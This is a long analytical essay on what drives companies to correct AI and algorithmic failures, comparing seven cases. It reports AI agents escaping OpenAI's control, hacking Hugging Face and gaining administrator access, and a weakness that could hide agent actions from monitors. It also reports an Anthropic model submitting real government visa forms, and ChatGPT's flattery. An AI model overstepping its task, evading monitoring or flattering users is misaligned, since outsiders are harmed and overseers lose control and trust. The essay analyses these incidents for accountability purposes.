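According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit filed on 16 November that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours, until human reviewers intervened. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. No court has tested Bonta's claim. If it is true, the new monitoring worked, but the response took about four times as long as the company's own limit.

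OpenAI then paused training and tool use by its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded by finding unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, which the company then fixed. OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors.

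This was a better check than waiting to see whether the repairs failed, and it confirmed that August's repairs had left serious weaknesses. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood reported several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

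The new restrictions did not guarantee that the next model would behave as intended. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests. Shelving a nearly finished product is expensive, but OpenAI lost less than it would have without a successor, GPT-6.2, which it announced in November.

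### Incidents that came to light late

OpenAI was slower to discover and report some other incidents. In June, one of its agents gained access to files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. In October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

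California alleges that OpenAI had made 27 incidents public by mid-November but told investigators of more than 80. The larger figure includes cases where agents got out of OpenAI's control without successfully breaking into an outside system. By late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These notices let the affected organisations protect themselves, but other developers cannot learn from incidents disclosed only to the victims.

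OpenAI found many of the older incidents by searching its records after July. Agents have an advantage here over the hospital risk score, because their actions can leave a detailed trail, and a developer that searches it may find harm that the victim never noticed. The late discoveries are therefore partly a sign that OpenAI had started looking properly.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asked companies to routinely log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

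### Anthropic's dropped pledge and the calls for a slower pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. The commitment was meant to make pauses less dependent on judgement in the moment. Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

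Anthropic's reason was that pausing alone might not make anyone safer, because if a careful developer stops to add safeguards while others carry on, the less careful ones get ahead and build the most powerful systems. The revised policy relies more on publishing risk reports and safety goals. Anthropic says it publishes some of its main goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap partly because many of them need several departments to work together. Missing one of these goals would embarrass the company but would not stop a training run.

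Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its 2026 article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The main objection to the change is that leading AI companies are usually close together, so the exception applies most of the time, and each company can point to the others as its reason for continuing. The headline proved too pessimistic, since both companies voluntarily stopped some work that summer while rivals were close behind. But those pauses lasted days or weeks, so they don't show whether a company would stop for a year if making a model safe took that long.

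On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others, but no company can carry out the other two alone. According to an ANI report that month, Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

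By November OpenAI had announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. This is still much more access than any outsider had to the hospital algorithms before researchers exposed their faults, but the programme would be less useful for finding a failure in a model that nobody had thought to include.

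### Why the companies accepted the cost

The victims' ability to complain mattered. Hugging Face had security staff who could detect the intrusion, reconstruct about 17,600 actions by the agents, and publish what they found. In the decision rule, this made *q* much higher than for a patient with a misleading risk score. *M* was also substantial, because the agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems and taken administrator control of part of them.

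Customers seem to have mattered less at first. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. But the company sells agents that businesses trust with their files and passwords, and few businesses would want an agent that goes beyond its task. Safer behaviour therefore makes the product better, as it did with face analysis. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, so they still have some *R*.

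The direct legal penalties look small. California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents once, the total would be $400,000, although it could count violations more broadly. The state also wants an order forcing OpenAI to change how it tests models, which could cost far more. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the suit singles out one company for a problem all the major developers share.

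That suit cannot have caused the August pauses, which came about three months earlier, though OpenAI would have expected legal trouble as soon as it knew what its agents had done. In *Pacing our model development*, the company also says it wants California to require monitoring of advanced models during training and testing. Such a law would be good for safety and would also make OpenAI's competitors pay for monitoring.

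The effect of staff pressure is harder to measure. Several senior people who worked on safety or ethics left OpenAI around the time of the pause, but the timing does not show why they left or whether their departures influenced the pause. At Anthropic, many employees and some senior leaders signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI staff had warned managers about weak security for years, and that some concluded managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Those warnings were mainly about spies and leaks, and OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection. If these accounts are right, internal warnings alone were not enough to make security the priority it became in August.

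The clearest evidence that companies were concerned about the danger itself comes from decisions that no victim had demanded, such as Anthropic's freeze in April. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another. The company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after a failure in internal tests, but by then it knew how much harm an escape could do, and outsiders cannot tell how much of its caution came from that knowledge.

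## How the seven cases compare, and how typical they are

The fastest correction in the seven cases took about two days, while UnitedHealth's tool has no confirmed correction after about four years. UnitedHealth denies that its tool was at fault. In the table, "the company" is whichever organisation could make the fix, and the times run from when someone there knew of the problem. Several of these times are estimates.

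| Case | Who could see the harm | Who paid | Cost of the fix to the company | Time from knowledge to correction | What forced it | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow's home-buying | Staff, then outside analysts | Mainly Zillow and its shareholders | Low, as the business was losing money | Months after staff warnings, 29 days after the first analysts' warning | Losses in its own accounts | Yes |
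| ChatGPT's flattery | Any user for silly praise, almost nobody for delusions | Users and people close to them | Almost nothing for the April update, some engagement for the wider tendency | About two days for the update, over three months for a less flattering default | Public ridicule for the update, unclear for the rest | The update stayed withdrawn, but milder flattery continued |
| Face analysis | Nobody, until researchers built a suitable test | People the software misclassified | Modest engineering, no lost revenue | 66 to 190 days | At least partly, an audit that named the companies | Better in the 2018 retest, unknown since |
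| Hospital algorithms | Researchers with patient records | Patients | Little for the risk score, about 18 months' work for the sepsis alarm | No confirmed release for the risk score, about 18 months for the alarm | Partly research findings | Unknown for the risk score, yes for the alarm where hospitals installed it |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Patients saw their own denials, the company saw the total | Patients and families | Probably high, in lost savings | No confirmed correction about four years after staff noted frequent reversals | Nothing yet, despite a lawsuit and new federal rules | No correction to judge |
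| Scam ads at Meta | Victims, regulators and staff | Scam victims | Up to $9.9bn to verify every advertiser | Years, and still partial | Threatened fines in Taiwan, wider pressure elsewhere | Not in China, where Meta disbanded the team |
| AI agents | The hacked organisations, and OpenAI through its logs | Those organisations and the developers | High, in paused training and delayed products | About eight weeks from the first sighting, three days after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in | Mainly the Hugging Face break-in | No, another agent escaped in September |

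### Three explanations

Companies might correct failures that outsiders can see, failures that cost them money, or failures they can fix without giving up revenue. All three explanations fit the April rollback of ChatGPT, so we can't tell from that case which one matters most.

The face-analysis audit is good evidence that visibility leads companies to fix failures, because publication changed what people knew about the software but not the software. But visibility is not enough. Meta limited its response to scam ads even though victims had complained, regulators were searching for the ads, and staff had estimated the revenue from them. Australia's government kept Robodebt going for almost three years after its victims appeared in the national press. Publicity isn't always necessary either, since Anthropic froze its training environments in April 2026 before any outsider had demanded it.

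It is harder to separate the effect of a company's own losses from that of the revenue it would give up by fixing the failure, because the two often favor the same response. Zillow was losing heavily and had little worthwhile revenue to protect. UnitedHealth and Meta lost little from the harm and would have given up a lot of revenue by preventing it. Both factors predict what these three companies did.

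The hospital risk score does let us separate the effect of a company's own losses from the effect of a cheap fix. Leaving the fault in place cost the developer almost nothing, and fixing it cost very little. A developer acting only to stop its own losses would have ignored the researchers, but this one worked with them on a repair. A cheap fix may therefore be enough to win a company's cooperation once somebody has found the fault.

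In the summer of 2026, by contrast, both the failure and the fix were expensive for OpenAI. It paused, so a large enough threat can outweigh lost revenue, at least for a few weeks.

Comparisons within one company are more informative because its size and management stay roughly the same. By its own account, Amazon improved its face analysis 19 months before it suspended police use, and only the suspension meant giving up sales. Amazon may also have disagreed that selling to police was wrong. Verifying advertisers would reduce Meta's revenue in Taiwan, as it would anywhere else, but Meta complied because Taiwan had made refusal more expensive than leaving the market.

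The cases suggest that visibility largely determines when a company starts to deal with a failure, and that the balance between lost revenue and penalties determines how much it does. Seven cases are too few to establish this, since three yes-or-no factors have eight possible combinations. The ratings may also be biased, because anyone who rates a company's losses as "high" or "low" already knows how the case turned out.

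A much larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), indirectly tests whether it matters who pays. It compares AI incidents with the risk warnings that companies must give investors in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed both before and after the incident, the researchers checked whether the company's filings had ever warned of that type of risk.

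The filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system broke down, made errors or was attacked, but only 2% of incidents involving disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information, or concentration of power, where the harm falls on society at large. Among the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, the share disclosed beforehand still differed by 52 percentage points, so differences between companies don't fully explain the gap. Coverage of fraud fell in between, with the filings missing 42% of incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues say this is partly because victims bear the losses and platforms are largely shielded from liability.

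One would expect this if companies pay attention mainly to harms that cost them money. But the study measured warnings to investors, and a company can warn of a risk without reducing it. It also doesn't show whether an undisclosed harm had cost the company money.

### Removing the example or the cause

Some of the corrections removed the example that had attracted attention but left its cause in place. OpenAI withdrew the update that people were mocking but kept an earlier, milder one, and Meta deleted the scam ads that Japanese regulators were likely to find.

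Removing the example is often a sensible first step because it limits the damage while engineers look for the cause. But it also stops the complaints. Embarrassment is part of *M* in the decision rule, so the company then has less reason to pay for the full repair.

To tell whether a developer has fixed the underlying fault or only removed the reported example, someone has to test cases that nobody has complained about. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about one medicine and the developer blocks all questions about it. A tester could ask about ten similar medicines. If the advice on those is as bad as before, the developer has removed only the example. Even a real change to the model may improve its score on a known test more than its performance in use, a possibility the face-analysis audits did not rule out.

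Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) give a rough idea of how common each kind of response is in *What Comes After Harm?*. They used a language model to classify what happened after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run record of controversies involving AI and algorithms. Those responsible made a public statement in 51% of the incidents. About 11% led to the removal of content or the recall of a product, about 11% to a change in the system's design, and 4% to the discontinuation of a product or feature. At most about 26% of incidents, then, led to any of these three outcomes. Xiao and colleagues warn that removals leave design flaws in place, so similar harm may recur.

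*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more encouraging figure. It found an explicit "mitigation action" in 6,893 of 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, or 71%. But its categories include legal enforcement by governments, and even avoidance and denial. It also counted articles, not incidents, so one widely reported incident can appear many times.

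### What the AI Incident Database shows

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses the AI Incident Database to examine how often companies respond publicly to failures. The database collects news reports so that developers can learn from one another's mistakes, and in March 2025 it contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Since 2023 its editors had been tagging reports as "responses" if they contained a public, official acknowledgement from an organisation allegedly responsible. Only 48 incidents had any tagged reports, and about 97% of those reports did not meet the definition. Some of the mistagged reports recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, and others quoted a company's reply to a journalist.

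The paper gives two totals for the tagged reports. It mostly uses 163, of which five were official responses, but one passage refers to five out of 64. The 163 is almost certainly correct, because it is 3.4% of 4,743, the share the paper gives. Five out of 163 is also 3%, which leaves the stated 97%, whereas five out of 64 would be 8%.

The 97% figure describes reports that editors had tagged, in most cases wrongly, and it excludes statements that a company made only when a reporter asked. It therefore doesn't mean that 97% of companies stay silent. Xiao and colleagues counted those statements, as well as denials, which helps explain why they found a statement in half of their incidents.

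A public response is also different from a correction. The sepsis alarm is one of the 48 incidents, and its tagged response quotes a spokesperson for the developer, Epic, saying that customers could tailor the model themselves. The quote doesn't mention that Epic was already working on a better version. By contrast, according to Richards and colleagues, the few official responses promised to learn from the incident but did not explain what the company had learned or would do differently.

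The paper also argues that having an identifiable culprit does not make a response more likely. One organisation was both developer and deployer in 45% of the incidents in the database, but in only 33% of those with responses. That is 16 incidents, compared with an expected figure of about 22, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the tagged responses didn't come from the companies anyway.

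The paper also makes a comparison that is closer to the seven cases. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but opened an official inquiry within a month when a later system harmed an organisation. One pair of incidents proves little, but OpenAI also acted much faster once its agents had harmed another company.

### The failures that nobody recorded

The database contains incidents that journalists chose to cover and volunteers then submitted, and almost all the reports are in English. Reporters prefer surprising or controversial stories. A handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each, so the number of entries can rise just because an editor has more free time.

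The OECD's monitor, which collects news articles automatically, has a different problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so it can count one incident several times if coverage continues for longer. The paper still considers such counts a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents go unreported.

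Two groups of failures are missing from any such record. Companies rarely announce the faults they find and fix before anyone is hurt, and leaving these out makes companies look worse at correction than they are. Other faults do harm for years without anyone connecting it to the software, as the hospital algorithms did until researchers examined them, and leaving these out has the opposite effect.

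The two errors don't necessarily cancel out. If 300 of 1,000 failures become public and 100 of those get fixed, the fix rate in the public record is 33%. If companies quietly fixed 600 of the other 700 and nobody ever found the remaining 100, the real rate would be 70%. If they quietly fixed only 100 and nobody found the other 600, the real rate would be 20%, with the same public record.

All seven cases became public, so they can't show what proportion of all failures companies correct. Evidence of how many failures stay private is rare, but California alleges that OpenAI made public only about a third of the incidents it reported to investigators.

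### What aviation and car recalls suggest

Aviation inspired the AI Incident Database, but aviation doesn't rely on a database alone. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of the airline, the manufacturer and the agency that regulates them, and publishes its findings. Airlines and manufacturers can't decide what its investigators see. METR and Redwood, by contrast, spent six days at OpenAI by agreement with the company.

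Aviation also protects people who report mistakes. Pilots can report errors and near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation that didn't cause an accident. NASA publishes many of the reports without names, so other crews can learn from errors that hurt nobody.

Investigators in the field look beyond the last person who made a mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a system used in aviation that classifies causes at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision, and the organisation. Applied to OpenAI's July incident, this classification would cover the staff and managers who missed the warnings as well as the agents.

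This kind of investigation can work for AI. Richards and colleagues cite a study of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, which identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. The study could be this detailed because transport investigators had published their reports. Most AI incidents have no comparable reports. Aviation also has the advantage that plane crashes don't go unnoticed.

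*The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) examines whether companies learn more from voluntary car recalls or from those a regulator forces on them. It uses data on all recalls by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999. Voluntary recalls did more than forced ones to reduce a carmaker's later forced recalls. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this at least partly to shallower learning after a forced recall. The effect differed between specialist carmakers and those with a broad range of models.

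Their measure has a weakness. A company that recalls cars voluntarily leaves fewer defects for the regulator to act on, so its forced recalls could fall even if its engineering did not improve. Companies that issue voluntary recalls may also be more careful to begin with.

Companies can also be under pressure when they act voluntarily. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) found that news coverage influenced voluntary recalls for severe defects but not for minor ones, and had no such effect on forced recalls. This supports the visibility explanation and suggests that publicity most affects decisions that managers are still free to make.

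Meta responded to Taiwan by verifying advertisers there but cancelled its plan for a worldwide programme, which looks like the shallow learning that Haunschild and Rhee describe. Companies may learn less from forced corrections than from voluntary ones, but a forced correction may be the only one available.

### Incident reporting rules in 2026

Reporting rules could fill some of the gaps in the record, but the existing rules are narrow and most reports made under them are confidential. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control or malicious misuse, within 15 days, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The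 limit is 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Members of the public can also report incidents.

The public can't obtain these reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with parts removed. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, as it does for pilots, but other developers learn nothing unless someone publishes the lessons. The first opportunity to do so is an annual report to the legislature, due on 1 January 2027 (California Office of Emergency Services, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

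New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), though New York's does not take effect until January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The EU has postponed the Act's main requirements for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

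In September 2026 the United States had no single federal law on whether AI developers must disclose dangerous incidents, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). The next month the White House's new AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force then asked a defence official to design a disclosure process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Federal agencies have published practices for responding to incidents during training, but these are voluntary.

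The demand followed a disclosure by Anthropic. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. This is close to the kind of near miss that aviation collects routinely, but the government learned of it because Anthropic searched its records and chose to report what it found.

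Congress is considering several proposals for a national law. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and would override some state reporting rules, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also tell investors about risks that could affect the company's finances, but this requirement produces few reports of actual incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. Publishing such records can improve safety. The same paper cites research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

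Of the seven cases, only the break-ins by AI agents clearly resemble the incidents California's law covers. Flattery, wrongly denied nursing care and scam ads would mostly fall outside it. A duty to report also applies only once someone notices an incident, so it would not have made any hospital count the sepsis cases its alarm missed.

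## Whether the incentive to correct survives as AI grows more capable

Reporting rules help people learn from past failures, but the larger hope behind iterative correction is that companies will keep making AI safer as it becomes much more powerful. None of the seven cases was a catastrophe, and a company's reasons to fix failures may change when it has more revenue to protect, closer rivals and a more dangerous product.

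### The optimistic argument

The hopeful view has four steps.

1. AI improves gradually, so each dangerous kind of failure first appears in a fairly weak system, where it does little harm.
2. The failure costs the deployer money, customers or reputation.
3. The deployer therefore fixes it.
4. Later systems inherit the fix.

The first and last steps come from OpenAI's 2025 statement on its policy of gradual release. The company has since given an example. It paused staff access to its misbehaving model for long tasks, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. In July 2026, OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

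The middle steps come from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that market forces will often give companies enough reason to prevent accidents, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Its main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which it describes as cautious and open about safety, leads the industry. Cruise, a more aggressive rival, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit known for its lax safety culture. The paper attributes these results partly to safety. That is plausible, especially for Cruise, but three companies are too few to rule out other causes, such as better technology.

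Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to fill the gaps the market leaves. They support transparency requirements, reporting of adverse events, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. All of these would make failures more visible, which would raise *q* and *M* in the decision rule. Their optimism therefore depends partly on policies that governments have only begun to adopt.

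Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has criticized the company's version. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the statement subtly pushes OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under such a rule, users would discover many of the failures. The statement is more guarded than his criticism suggests. In it, OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release. It might limit those models to trusted users or release only things the AI has made.

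The seven cases bear directly on the first three steps. Warnings appeared before the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI didn't act on them in time. Biased risk scores cost their developer almost nothing, and Meta earned revenue from ads that cheated users. The evidence on the fourth step is mixed. OpenAI's Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in a test based on the break-in, but another OpenAI agent escaped in September.

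The break-in also counts against the assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment and that a system must prove itself in minor work before anyone trusts it with more. The agents did their damage during a test, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. No case shows how companies would handle a system whose first serious failure was a catastrophe, so the argument about such systems has to rely on theory and on comparisons with smaller failures.

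### Rivals and the price of a pause

The more a company earns from a model, the more it loses by pausing the model to fix it. If a two-week pause costs 2% of annual revenue, a company with $10bn in revenue loses $200m and one with $100bn loses $2bn. But the larger company also has more customers to lose if it leaves a fault in place, so *M* tends to grow with *R*. Growth weakens the incentive mainly where penalties stay fixed, since a $500m fine is 5% of the smaller company's revenue but 0.5% of the larger one's.

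Competition also makes pausing riskier, because customers who leave during a pause may not come back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to calculate how strong this effect could be. In the model, three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They divide their computing power among serving customers, developing more capable models, and safety research. Danger rises with capability but falls as safety knowledge builds up, and with the paper's parameter values, a slower race is safer. The racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a common rule set the pace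 that best served all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

A company in the model delays by another month only if the delay removes enough risk. Each month of waiting costs it 0.25% in postponed income. It counts only a third of the risk that its speed adds, because its two rivals bear the rest, and so requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.75%. At racing speed, one more month would lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by 8.3 percentage points, 11 times the required reduction. The companies race anyway because they would probably lose the commercial prize if they arrived late.

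These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest at the level needed to make companies race at the assumed speed, so we can't use the model to judge whether the real contest is that strong. The contest also explains less of the extra danger if AI is safer to begin with. Its share falls from 65% to 44% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed falls from 75% to 25%.

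Gan's model helps explain why a company might hesitate to stop alone. When one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, such an agreement doesn't slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Complete openness does slow it, because no company could get ahead if all of them published their discoveries immediately, but real companies publish late and keep some findings private.

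The pressure to neglect safety may be greatest on companies that are behind. In a behavioural experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people competed in a simplified race where the unsafe option was faster. They chose it more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Executives with lawyers and a board may behave differently from people playing a game, but the result is a reason not to judge a whole industry by how carefully its leading company behaves.

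Competition can also make AI safer, because business customers have their own reputations to protect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Every agency therefore has a reason to spend on safety, and together they generally spend more than would maximise the industry's profit.

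The developer has a weaker incentive because its safety training benefits every agency, but the developer recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. Suppose $1m of extra training would save the agencies $1.5m and the developer could capture half of the saving. It would spend $1m to get back $750,000, so it wouldn't do the training, even though the industry as a whole would be better off with it.

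Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents cost the firms that use the model. Demand from business customers should therefore do most to prevent failures that hurt those customers, such as an agent deleting a client's files. It gives much less protection to people who never deal with the firm. The pauses of 2026 show that leading companies will accept some lost revenue when their agents cause trouble, but the pauses were short.

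### Errors that users cannot see

A customer has to recognise reliability to pay for it. Recognising it becomes harder as AI takes on work its users couldn't do themselves. Someone who can't program will notice that an application crashes but probably not that it leaves a database open to thieves.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 serious errors a month. Users catch 40 of them, and each error they catch costs the company $10,000 in refunds and lost business. The company loses $400,000 a month, so it gains from a fix that costs $100,000 a month and removes the errors. A newer assistant makes only 50 serious errors, but they are subtler and users catch five. The company now loses $50,000 a month, so the same fix would cost more than it saves, even if the hidden errors do more harm than the old ones did.

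John Wentworth, who works on how to make AI do what people intend, argued in his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that common training methods make this problem worse. He imagines a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon write programs that fail without reporting errors. Customers still have the same trouble, but the errors go unfixed because nobody at the company sees them. Wentworth thinks training a model on human ratings has the same effect. It removes some faults but also favours answers whose faults the raters overlook, which can happen without any intention to deceive.

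A hidden fault produces no complaints, so it adds nothing to a deployer's *M*. ChatGPT's flattering update is only a partial example, because the A/B test didn't detect the flattery but users were mocking it within days.

Trial and error also improves only what someone can measure. In an example that Wentworth quotes, a campaigner can test ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the best one, but Bob can't learn from those tests whether he should want Alice to win. Similarly, a company can measure subscription renewals far more easily than whether its advice improved customers' lives. If the two diverge, the company has a commercial reason to fix whatever reduces renewals and may sincerely believe that nothing else is wrong. Cheng and colleagues found such a divergence. People preferred flattering advice even though it made them worse at judging their own conduct.

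Some harms also take too long to appear. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and did its damage over decades. Even a company that expected to pay for such harm would care less about it than about a loss this year. At an interest rate of 5%, a $1bn penalty due in 20 years is equivalent to paying about $377m today, and the managers who made the decision will probably have left by then.

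Better tests could restore some of the incentive. OpenAI has trained models to write critiques that help people find flaws in a model's output, and it looks for safety methods that improve as models do. Narayanan and Kapoor note that developers can look inside a model that may be deceiving them, which gives them an advantage over it. But a developer sees the results of its private tests first, and if it loses nothing from a fault, it has little reason to pay for the tests or publish the results. Outsiders with access to the model can put pressure on the company by publishing their own results, as the researchers who tested face-analysis software did.

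How much any test can reveal is disputed. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 reply to Wentworth, considers whether very careful developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and gradually make it accept correction fully. It puts the odds at roughly 11%, so it agrees with Wentworth that the plan would probably fail but disagrees about whether failure is certain. It compares the task to finding out whether a student understands algebra. The student may be cheating or may have memorised a few tricks, but harder questions with the teacher out of the room still provide evidence. A commenter answered that people who test one thing as a stand-in for another usually misunderstand how the two are related.

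The same commenter accepted that market feedback can work if a fair number of customers can recognise problems. Most drivers can't judge a car's brakes, for example, but they benefit if fleet buyers and testing organisations can. Similarly, AI companies could remain under pressure to correct failures even when most users can no longer judge their products, as long as enough expert customers still can. That pressure would be much weaker if the experts lost that ability too.

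Wentworth's essay also leaves room for learning from small failures. A catastrophe may allow no second attempt, but developers can still study milder failures beforehand, and they can create faulty models on purpose to see how the faults arise. Anthropic did this when it trained a model in environments it knew were flawed. But such experiments put less commercial pressure on a company than an ordinary product failure does. A model that misbehaves only in an experiment may still serve customers well, so the company can learn exactly what is wrong and have no immediate financial reason to fix it.

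### Moving the cost back to the company

A company may lose little from a fault that everyone can see if the harm falls on outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm.

More capable AI won't necessarily be harder to hold to account. Agents can hurt more strangers than a chatbot can, but the break-ins of 2026 left detailed logs, and the victims were able to complain. How *q* changes will depend on what the system does and who keeps the records.

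History gives some reason for hope. Narayanan and Kapoor describe races to the bottom on safety in American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Companies could cut costs at the expense of workers or customers who could not easily judge the danger. The races ended once regulation made companies pay for the harm. Taiwan had a similar effect on Meta by threatening large fines for scam ads.

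The historical examples mostly involve deaths and injuries that people could count. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. They also see limits to liability, since victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development. Regulators could act too late if companies adopt AI very quickly, although Narayanan and Kapoor had found no examples of this in high-stakes work as of their 2025 essay.

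In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment whether it applies to the developer or to the firms that use its AI model. A strict standard also reduces profits for both, which could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak safety rules can reduce investment. Tsoy doesn't find this effect and attributes it to the earlier model's simpler assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether a weak rule is better than none.

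### Harm larger than the company

Liability can't make a company lose more than it has, and the accident model behind the decision rule already includes this limit. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that are "judgment proof", or unable to pay the full amount a court might award against them. They have too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take up dangerous activities, because part of the cost will fall on others.

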